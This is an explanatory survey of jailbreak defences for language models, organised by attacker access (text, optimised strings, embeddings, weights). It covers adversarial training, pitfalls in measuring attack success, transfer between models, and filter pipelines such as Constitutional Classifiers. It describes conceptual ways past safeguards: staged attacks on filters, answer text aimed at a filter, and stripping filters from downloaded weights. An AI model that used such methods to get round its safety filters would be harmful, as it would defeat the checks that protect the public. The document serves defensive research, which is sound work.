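# Attacker access levels in jailbreak defence: what defences assume and whether robustness carries over

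## What an attacker can see and change

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to produce an answer its safeguards should have prevented, such as a working phishing email or instructions for a weapon. Every defence against jailbreaks assumes something about the attacker. For instance, a filter that screens incoming messages works only if messages have to pass through it, and someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer can leave the filter out. Judging whether a defence works therefore requires knowing what the attacker can see and change.

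*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey, formally defines jailbreak attacks made of text. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that a safety-trained model $M$ would normally refuse and rewrites it into a jailbreak prompt $P_j$. The model then returns an answer $R = M(P_j)$. The attack succeeds if a judge, which may be a person or a program, finds that $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. The judge uses the original request because the rewriting may have made the intent unrecognisable.

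The basic safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer fine-tunes it, continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples so that the model refuses harmful requests. Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Pre-filters screen the request, a system prompt places the developer's standing instructions before the user's text, fine-tuning changes the model, decoding controls steer or interrupt the choice of words, and post-filters check the finished answer. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the other defences are lost when somebody copies the weights to another machine.

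### One request, from text to answer

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for a phishing email. The provider's software may screen the text of the request, then adds the system prompt and passes everything to a tokeniser, which splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Every attack that consists of a string enters as text in the same way, whether a person wrote the string or a search program assembled it token by token.

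The model then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) denotes the embedding of a token $v$ by $E(v)$, a vector of $k$ numbers. Each layer transforms these vectors, and the intermediate results are the model's activations, or latents. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can change the embeddings or activations directly, without looking for a string that would produce the altered values. The weights determine all of these computations, so an attacker who changes the weights changes the model for every later request.

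The last layer assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next in the answer. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. An attacker who can see these probabilities can tell whether a small change to the request has made a refusal less likely, even while the visible answer is still a refusal. Gradients are more informative because they measure how much a tiny change to each number in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. Computing them requires the weights.

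### Four access levels

| Access level | What the attacker changes | What the attacker sees | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The wording of the request | Answers | Any user of a hosted model |
| Optimised token strings | The request, token by token | Output probabilities or gradients, from the target or from a similar model | Users of interfaces that return probabilities; anyone with an open-weight model |
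| Embeddings and activations | Numbers inside the model while it processes a request | All internal numbers | Anyone running an open-weight model |
| Weights | The model itself | Everything, or only answers in the case of a hosted fine-tuning service | Anyone with a copy of the weights; customers of fine-tuning services |

Text and optimised strings differ in how the attacker finds them, but both reach the model as ordinary text, so "text-level attack" covers both. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) separates planning an attack from executing it, and classifies each attack by the highest access that either phase needs. Finding a string may take a gradient search that uses a lot of compute, but anyone with a chat window can then use the string. A provider of a hosted model has to worry about both phases, because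 one person with the weights of a similar model can supply strings to many people who have no weights.

In an embedding attack, the attacker can feed the model vectors that correspond to no token in its vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) noted that most threat models of the time left such attacks out, because hosted interfaces usually accept only natural language. Attackers can use them on open-weight models, however, and the paper judged them considerably more powerful, at least for the time being, than searches over strings.

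Anyone with a copy of a model has access to its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists three routes to weight access: open release, a leak, and a provider's fine-tuning interface. Because of the third route, access levels don't form a simple ranking, since a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model changes its weights without ever seeing an activation or a gradient. Similarly, the survey *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious fine-tuning and parameter editing as distinct threats, not simply stronger versions of prompting through a public interface.

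In late 2026 this level is a practical concern, because capable open-weight models are in wide use. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the top eight models on one prominent leaderboard in October were closed, but open ones trailed by only a few months, and businesses favour them because they usually cost less and can run locally. Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models and can shut down accounts, but a downloaded model comes without such filters and nobody can revoke it. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* also connects the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Some developers plan for this attacker. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned its own open-weight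 model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to study the worst case.

### Why "black-box" and "white-box" are too coarse

Most papers describe the attacker's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, which are older terms from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for auditors. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds limited inside information, such as embeddings, activations or output probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

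Other authors define the access levels differently. An attacker who can obtain output probabilities through a programming interface is grey-box for Hong and colleagues but black-box for Verma and colleagues. The disagreement over "white-box" matters more. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the white-box attacker can modify any parameter and fine-tune the model. Xu and colleagues give their white-box attacker access to the parameters and gradients, but only for optimising prompts. Their attacker cannot fine-tune the model or use prefill, an interface feature that lets the user write the opening of the model's answer. A defence can therefore do well in a "white-box" evaluation in the narrower sense without being tested against an attacker who changes the model's parameters.

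The word "access" is also ambiguous, because it can mean seeing a model's activations or changing them. Casper and colleagues count viewing activations as grey-box access, but their table of techniques lists latent-space attacks only for people with close to full access. A threat model has to specify whether the attacker can see activations and whether they can change them.

Sorting attacks by what they modify avoids much of this confusion. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes rephrased prompts, modified tokens and continuous changes to embeddings. Che and colleagues separate input-space attacks from model tampering, their term for changes to activations or weights. Combining the two schemes gives roughly the four levels in the table.

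### Static, adaptive and transfer attacks

Two attackers with the same access can differ in how much they use it. A static attack, such as a fixed template or a published list of prompts, is prepared without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defended system. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks on GPT-5.2 through its public interface and obtained harmful answers to 4.7% of requests on average. Most fixed rewritings had success rates near zero, so testing only static attacks would have made the model look almost immune, but one method that adjusted its prompts to the model's replies reached 41.8%.

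In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on one model and uses it on another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences for models that attackers reach only through text, includes attacks in which the attacker computes gradients on a substitute model and sends the finished string to the target. Attacks usually lose some strength when transferred. In an early measurement from image recognition, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained two networks to withstand small changes to pictures, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On the harder of their two image collections, the network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks with full access and 64% against attacks without it.

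Transfer between models is easy to confuse with the carry-over of robustness between access levels. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was developed on. Robustness carries over if a model that resists one kind of attacker also resists another, for example if a model that resists changes to its embeddings also resists text attacks. When a string optimised on model A fails on model B, B may be robust, or the string may fit A too closely.

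### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model to behave safely on inputs or internal states chosen to make it fail. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that later work has kept. In the notation that Xhonneux and colleagues use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\ \max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $f_\theta$ for the model with those weights. $D$ is the training data, $x$ an input from it, $y$ the output the developer wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The attacker's change to $x$ is $\delta$, and the perturbation set $T(x)$ contains every change the threat model allows.

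The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the perturbation set $T(x)$ for the most damaging change. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. If the loss is small for every change in $T(x)$, no permitted attack can succeed, which is the guarantee Mądry and colleagues wanted. The guarantee is weaker in practice because nobody can search the whole set. Their repeated gradient-based searches ended at about equally damaging changes. They took this as evidence that much worse ones are hard to find with such methods, though they could not rule out isolated exceptions.

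With language models, the attacker usually wants one particular harmful answer, so training raises the probability of a safe answer under attack and lowers that of the harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues compare two perturbation sets. In the first, $\delta$ is a string of $m$ tokens that the attacker appends to the request, and the plus sign means joining the two. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, far too many to try. In the second, the attacker may shift each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$, and can use gradients to find the direction directly.

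So the same formula yields a token-level or embedding-level defence, depending on what goes into $T(x)$, and its guarantee covers only that set. Changes to the weights do not fit into $T(x)$ because they alter $\theta$, which the defender chooses in this formula. A defence against them needs a different training objective.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

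$$ASR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of up to } K \text{ answers to request } i \text{ passes the judge}\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of requests and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula counts requests, not attempts, so $K$ matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31%. The winner had 392 answers per request to choose from and the loser had one. At 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98%.

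Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get past a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to the open-weight model Llama 2. None succeeded on a single try. With 100 tries each, half of the requests got at least one answer that their stricter judge counted as a success, though the figure was near 42% in an informal check by hand. Some evaluations also pool several attacks and report an at-least-one ASR, the share of requests for which any attack in the set succeeds. This rate is always at least as high as the ASR of the best single attack, and it tends to rise as the set grows.

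A measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages. Measured success was 96.0% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that followed the grading instructions of StrongREJECT, which rate from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully an answer serves the harmful request. Many of the answers merely translated the request back into English. Hong and colleagues kept the judge and the saved answers fixed and varied only the description of the request given to the judge. Success rates were 71 to 87 percentage points higher with the attacker's disguised wording than with the original. A judge can also mislead when it is equally accurate on the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail on 50% of requests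 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected scores are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two.

The sample of requests matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten prompts from a published set that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. Answering a prompt that breaks no rule raises the ASR but doesn't show that safety failed.

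A low ASR does not necessarily mean that a model is robust. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plainly worded requests that Hong and colleagues sent it, but to an average of 24.8% after the 16 attacks had rewritten them. In some cases the model failed to interpret the disguised request.

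## When robustness at one level should imply robustness at another

Someone who holds a model's weights can still send it ordinary requests or change only the embeddings. They can therefore use every attack available to a chat user, so a model that withstood all of their attacks would also withstand the chat user's. This containment argument is the main theoretical reason to expect robustness against attackers with deeper access to carry over to those with shallower access.

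### Nested sets of attacks

Let $\ell_\theta(x,a)$ be the loss when an attacker applies the attack $a$ to the harmful request $x$ on a model with weights $\theta$. The loss is higher the more fully the answer serves the harmful request. The worst-case loss over a set $S$ of permitted attacks is

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in S}\ \ell_\theta(x,a)\Big]$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the error rate of an image classifier under attack in the same way. Adding attacks to $S$ can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the sets nest, the losses follow the same order:

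$$S_{text}\subseteq S_{emb}\subseteq S_{act}\subseteq S_{weights}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{L}(S_{text})\le\mathcal{L}(S_{emb})\le\mathcal{L}(S_{act})\le\mathcal{L}(S_{weights})$$

The sets of attacks available at each access level nest because an attacker with more access can imitate one with less. An attacker who controls the embeddings can reproduce any string by feeding in the embeddings of its tokens. One who controls the activations can reproduce the effect of any change to the embeddings by writing suitable values into the first layer, and one who has the weights can choose not to alter them. This nesting does not extend to customers of a fine-tuning service.

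The inequality means that a small worst-case loss under embedding attacks guarantees a small one under text attacks, but even perfect robustness to text attacks puts no limit on what embedding attacks can do. It also follows that one working text jailbreak proves the model is not robust to attackers with deeper access.

At the weight-access end of the chain, the bound is uninformative unless the threat model restricts the attacker. An attacker who can change the weights without limit could replace the model with an unsafe one, so $\mathcal{L}(S_{weights})$ would be as high as possible for every model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers working on image classifiers never allowed such changes, because an attacker could trivially train the classifier to be inaccurate. Changing the weights makes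 more sense as an attack on language models, because the attacker wants harmful information from the model and doesn't mind damaging its other abilities.

Unlimited changes to embeddings are a less clear case. An image classifier cannot withstand unlimited changes to a picture, because the attacker can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. A language model doesn't have to preserve a label. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the goal as avoiding harmful content regardless of the prompt that elicits it, and a model could in principle do so for every possible input vector. Rando and colleagues mention the view that this makes jailbreaks conceptually simpler than the older image problem, but they think the problem has become harder.

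### Three tokens on a line

A one-dimensional example can show how the argument can fail, although real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings at 0, 1 and 2, and every request is a single token. A text attacker can choose only among those three points, while an embedding attacker can choose any number.

A developer trains a model to refuse whenever the input lies within 0.1 of point 0. Even if an exhaustive search of that interval finds no harmful answer, the model may comply at token point 1. The interval and the set of token points share only point 0, so neither contains the other and the inequality does not apply. A second developer trains a model to refuse at all three token points, 0, 1 and 2. No text attack can succeed against this model, but it may comply at 0.5, which no token produces. An embedding-level guarantee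 covers every text attack only if it holds on a set that includes all three token points, such as the interval from 0 to 2.

In real models, too, the neighbourhoods that researchers study can be small compared with the gaps between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, where distance is the largest difference between two embeddings in any coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper's analysis uses a radius of 0.001, one-thirtieth of the smallest distance, so a ball of that radius around any token contains no other token.

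Xhonneux and colleagues use a different measure, straight-line distance, and let each embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. By comparison, two vectors of average length at right angles are 141% of that length apart. Their embedding set could not contain their suffix set at any radius, because a suffix adds tokens to the request and the embedding attacker cannot. Mathematical certificates have the same problem. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a heuristic bound from the geometry of the embedding layer, and lists token-level changes that exceed the certified radius as one of its limitations.

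The choice of training prompts matters as well as the radius. Hu and colleagues divide the error of adversarial training into two parts, one from training prompts that cover natural language poorly and one from failing to find the worst change near each prompt. They argue that existing methods address the second and neglect the first. A harmful request in the past tense or in another language can fall outside the radius around every training prompt, even though nobody optimised it against the model.

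To remedy this, they generate many more prompts with another language model and train around each one. They prove that the average worst-case loss over generated prompts is close to that over natural prompts if the generator imitates natural prompts well. If the average total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\eta$, and the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the gap is at most $2M\eta$. Because this bounds only an average over prompts, a rare string can still succeed without violating it. Better coverage reduces the shortfall, but the small balls around the prompts still don't contain all text.

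*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) provides a counterpart to the other half of the toy example. It reports that adversarial embeddings usually stop working when they are moved to the nearest real tokens. A successful embedding attack therefore shows that the embedding-level guarantee is missing, but not that a text attack exists.

Training inside small balls may still help against text attacks. All inputs pass through the same weights, so training near point 0 may well change what the model does at point 1. Experimental results differ on how much. Xhonneux and colleagues found substantial gains against text jailbreaks, but in *SecPO* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in material that a model processes, none of six embedding-level set-ups improved on training with fixed text attacks.

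### When the test misses the worst case

The inequality concerns the worst attack in each set, but a test only reports the worst attack that somebody found. If $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ denotes the loss measured in a test, then

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(S_{emb})\le\mathcal{L}(S_{emb})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{L}(S_{text})\le\mathcal{L}(S_{emb})$$

Both quantities on the left are below the same number, but that doesn't determine which of them is larger. So a model can pass an embedding-level test and then fail a text-level one, even when the embedding set contains every string.

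Removing the limit on the size of embedding changes doesn't solve this problem. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) sets no such limit, to probe a model's worst behaviour. Hu and colleagues also set the radius to infinity in training and limit the attack only by its number of steps. A short search still explores only a small part of this unlimited region.

The best-documented failed searches come from attacks on image classifiers. The usual attack follows gradients, so it fails if the defence makes them useless, even when the damaging inputs remain. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences whose creators had claimed robustness to attackers with full access, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the original papers' threat models, new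 attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so ordinary gradients carry no information. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy in its creators' test with full access, but only 67% against images prepared on another model. Full access should have reduced accuracy at least as much, because an attacker with full access can also use the images from the other model. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with an approximation, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they list for adversarial training alone.

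They recommend looking for this reversal in any evaluation. The containment argument is therefore useful even where it gives no guarantee, because if text attacks succeed more often than embedding attacks on the same model, the embedding search was too weak. They list other warning signs, such as random sampling that finds damaging inputs where gradient-based search found none, or a success rate that stays flat as the permitted change grows.

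Masking can also arise without anyone designing it. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits to withstand small changes to every pixel, then tested it against changes limited by total straight-line distance. Accuracy was 78.1% under a gradient-based attack but 14.0% under an attack that used no gradients, because the network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are exactly 0, so raising them slightly changes nothing and the gradient is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't show the attacker which pixels to raise above the threshold. Networks trained on several kinds of noise at once also learned to ignore low pixel values, and the better of them kept only 52.4% accuracy against the strongest attack on each image.

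First tests of language-model defences have also been too optimistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reports attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that a re-evaluation of the circuit-breaker defence at the embedding level reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models.

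Automated searches over strings are even less reliable. In 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that people were better than automated methods at finding worst-case text attacks. A low success rate for text attacks is therefore especially weak evidence that the worst-case rate is low, which is a good reason to test embedding attacks even on a model that outsiders can reach only through text.

### Safeguards that stay with the provider

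So far both sides of the inequality have referred to the same model, but in practice they may not. Rando and colleagues observe that an evaluation of a commercial model often covers a whole system, including filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

Suppose a provider's filter blocks 95% of the jailbreaks that would work on the unfiltered model. If 60% of a set of prompts jailbreak the unfiltered model, only 3% jailbreak the hosted system. An attacker who runs the same prompts on a downloaded copy succeeds with 60% again, without any embedding attack or fine-tuning. Access to the weights lets the attacker avoid the filter as well as use new attacks, so robustness doesn't carry over here even when the prompts are identical.

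Inferring the hosted system's robustness from the bare model's is safer than the reverse. A filter that can only block answers cannot make a harmful answer more likely, so a worst-case guarantee for the bare model would also hold for the hosted system. The bare model may have no such guarantee, though, if its developer relied on the filter. A fair comparison of access levels has to keep the same safeguards at each level or report which ones the attacker could leave out.

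### Lessons from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has a longer record of cases where neither set of attacks contains the other. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 classes of photographs and tested them against 32 attacks. The attacks covered several strengths of each of five types: three kinds of pixel noise, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, and elastic warping. Training against strong warping generally improved accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under every other type of attack. The conclusions also depended on the strengths chosen, because comparing attacks at a single strength, or at mismatched strengths, can make one look much more dangerous than another.

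Some kinds of robustness carried over better than others. Pixel noise can be limited by the largest change to any pixel or by straight-line distance. Training against noise limited by distance gave slightly lower accuracy on noise limited by largest change than training on that noise directly, but higher accuracy on all the other attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a trade-off between robustness to two kinds of attack can be unavoidable. In their simplified task, one strong feature usually matches the correct label, and many weak features each carry a little information about it. An attacker limited to spread-out noise can change every feature slightly, which is enough to make all the weak features point to the wrong label. An attacker limited to concentrated noise can make one large change and reverse the strong feature. An input whose strong feature indicates A while its weak features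 indicate B could therefore be an A after spread-out noise or a B after concentrated noise, and the two are statistically identical. Any answer the classifier gives is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100% and average 50%, the same as random guessing.

The conflict was milder in trained networks. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour pictures, a network trained against spread-out noise kept 71.0% accuracy under that noise but 16.4% under concentrated noise. Robustness carried over much better from a network trained against concentrated noise, which kept 66.2% under concentrated noise and 53.4% under spread-out noise. A network trained on both kept 61.1% when the attacker could pick the more damaging kind for each image, about five points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without any trade-off. Training on both therefore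 recovered most of the loss.

Robustness to two sets of attacks separately does not imply robustness to their combinations. Another network, trained on spread-out noise and on small rotations and shifts, kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. Similarly, testing a language model on reworded requests and then on altered embeddings does not test it on reworded requests with altered embeddings.

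Later papers test a wider range of attacks, but the problem remains. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes a benchmark with 23 types of change on six datasets. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures a net loss when gains and losses in robustness are summed across attack types. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews new training objectives, larger networks and combinations of networks, and concludes that the gains remain limited. These results don't refute the containment argument, because the sets overlap but none contains another. However, they make it unwise to assume that robustness will automatically carry over between an embedding neighbourhood and the text outside it.

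### Attacks that move between models

Whether an attack works on a second model is a separate question, and the answer also depends on the access level. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which change numbers inside the model. Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ coordinates and combines it with a fixed vector $w$:

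$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The second network represents the same information in different coordinates. With an invertible matrix $Q$, its internal vector is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its output vector is $Q^{T}w$. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input does the same damage to both.

An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the internal vector changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ but the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For example, if one network stores the number that determines its output in its first coordinate and the other stores it in its second, raising the first coordinate changes the output of only one of them.

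For a general result, the authors let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection and let $\delta$ be the most damaging vector of a given length. The transfer ratio $R$ is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first. It is positive or negative with equal probability, so its average is zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

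For $H=4096$, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 0.0125, so roughly 1.25% of the effect survives. The paper's bound on extreme values puts the probability that at least 10% survives below three in a billion.

However, the second network is no safer than the first. A rotation preserves lengths, so an attacker who optimises directly against the second network gets the full effect with a vector of the same length. When an embedding attack built for one network fails on another, that failure is therefore not evidence of robustness. If $Q$ stretches some directions instead of rotating them, the two networks still give the same answer to every text, but a change of a given size to the internal vector can do more damage in one than in the other. So even if we knew a model's answer to every text, we would not know how well it resists changes to its activations.

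Experiments with language models fit the theory fairly well. Gupta and colleagues took eight models in three groups, with equal vector sizes within each group. They optimised soft prompts, which are freely chosen embeddings placed before the request, against one model and applied them to the others in its group. In most cases, the soft prompts had little effect on the other models. However, they transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama model, produced by fine-tuning it on three different datasets, often with the same success rate as on the version they were optimised against. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.9 for versions of the Llama model and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

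The authors acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the soft prompts varied considerably in strength between runs, even on the model they were optimised for. The result for fine-tuned versions still matters for open-weight models, because many models in circulation are modified copies of a few originals, and an embedding attack on an original may work on its modified copies without further effort.

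Text attacks do not always transfer either, because real models are not functionally identical. When Gupta and colleagues optimised a string on two models that handle both images and text, its success rate on 14 others ranged from 0% to 100%. Hu and colleagues explain such differences by distinguishing two kinds of prompt. In their account, some prompts work on many models because they naturally tend to precede harmful answers, while others exploit the peculiarities of one model.

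Similarity between models helps predict which case applies. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. They measured similarity by checking whether two models' activations place the same harmless prompts close together. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not protect a model from jailbreaks developed on another.

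## Defences around hosted models, and interface features that widen access

Experiments on transfer usually send prompts straight to a model, but the provider of a hosted model can run other programs between the user and the model. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface, either a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The defences that providers build around their models depend on users having no other way to reach them.

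### From request to filtered answer

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, treat a defence pipeline as a wrapper that turns one system into another. An input filter $f_q$ gives each request $q$ a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks, and an output filter $f_r$ does the same for the answer $m(q)$ that the model $m$ produces. With thresholds $t_q$ and $t_r$, the user receives

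$$p(m)(q)=\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q)<t_q \text{ and } f_r(m(q))<t_r\\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the phishing email example, the model never processes the request if its score reaches the input threshold. Otherwise the model writes the email, or refuses because of its safety training. The output filter then scores the text, and the pipeline delivers or withholds it. A jailbreak has to get past both filters and the model's training. If each of the three let through 10% of harmful requests, independently of the others, one request in a thousand would get a harmful answer. In practice the failures are not independent, because an attacker can design a prompt to get past all three.

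The filters are usually language models fine-tuned or instructed to classify text. Lowering a filter's threshold for blocking stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Its success rate against jailbreaks therefore means little without its false refusal rate.

A pipeline of this kind assumes that the attacker sends text, sees only answers or refusals, and cannot remove the filters. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, which target machine-optimised strings, also work from outside the model and share these assumptions. The provider can also make repeated attacks less likely to succeed by limiting each customer's requests and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of working if the provider closes the account after ten attempts, but it is almost certain to work if the attacker gets 10,000.

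The assumption that attackers see only answers can fail in small ways. McKenzie and colleagues point out that an interface may reveal which component blocked a request, as Claude Opus 4's did in 2025. Some providers also offer their moderation filter as a separate service, so an attacker can test prompts on it without involving the model. McKenzie and colleagues attacked an open-source pipeline on which the best existing attack had a 0% success rate for a set of clearly harmful requests. They succeeded 71% of the time by attacking the components in stages with black-box access, and 33% of the time by transfer without any contact with the target. The conditions favoured the defence, because they had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate.

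### An early attempt on a single topic

In late 2024 it was unclear whether filters could stop jailbreaks on even one narrow subject. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to stop models from helping a user build a bomb while leaving all their other abilities intact. They assumed an attacker who knew the instructions given to the model and the filter, and who could see output probabilities from every component. Few API customers have that much access, so a defence that withstood this attacker would probably have held up in ordinary use.

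The researchers graded the answers themselves and counted only those with practical detail well beyond an encyclopaedia article. They avoided an automated judge because a developer could install the same judge as an output filter. The filter would then block exactly the answers that the judge counts as successes, and the defence would look perfect by construction.

For most of the filters, the researchers calculated how strict the threshold would have to be to stop every successful jailbreak in a test, and what share of ordinary requests the filter would then refuse. They considered a filter broken if that share was above 5%. Every defence they tested, including safety training and adversarial training, failed against at least one type of attack. A filter built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, could stop three types of attack while refusing no more than 0.24% of ordinary requests.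 To stop a fourth type, in which the model's answer carried text aimed at the filter, it would have had to refuse every ordinary request. The weaker filters did better on that test, and the researchers concluded that the GPT-4o filter's greater ability had made it vulnerable in a new way.

Their own filter processed the request and answer together and worked through a checklist before deciding. In a public challenge, participants got past it six times in more than 3,000 attempts. It missed only one of 321 existing jailbreaks, but that one worked consistently, so the filter would offer little protection if attackers shared it. The filter gave only a yes or a no, so there was no threshold to tighten.

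### Constitutional Classifiers

Three members of that team also worked on the best-documented pipeline from a major developer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably obtain detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a domain. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting all ten is then about 0.6%. Real projects are not this simple, but the example shows why Sharma, Tong and colleagues worried less about occasional leaks.

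The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted and forbidden. For instance, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Automated tools then translate these examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The developers add harmless text to reduce false refusals. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

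Chat users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output filter cannot wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the pipeline cuts the answer off once the estimate passes the threshold. A later, lower estimate can't undo the cut, so the relevant quantity after $k$ tokens is the highest estimate so far:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid t_{1:k})=\max_{j\le k}\ \sigma\big(z(t_{1:j})\big)$$

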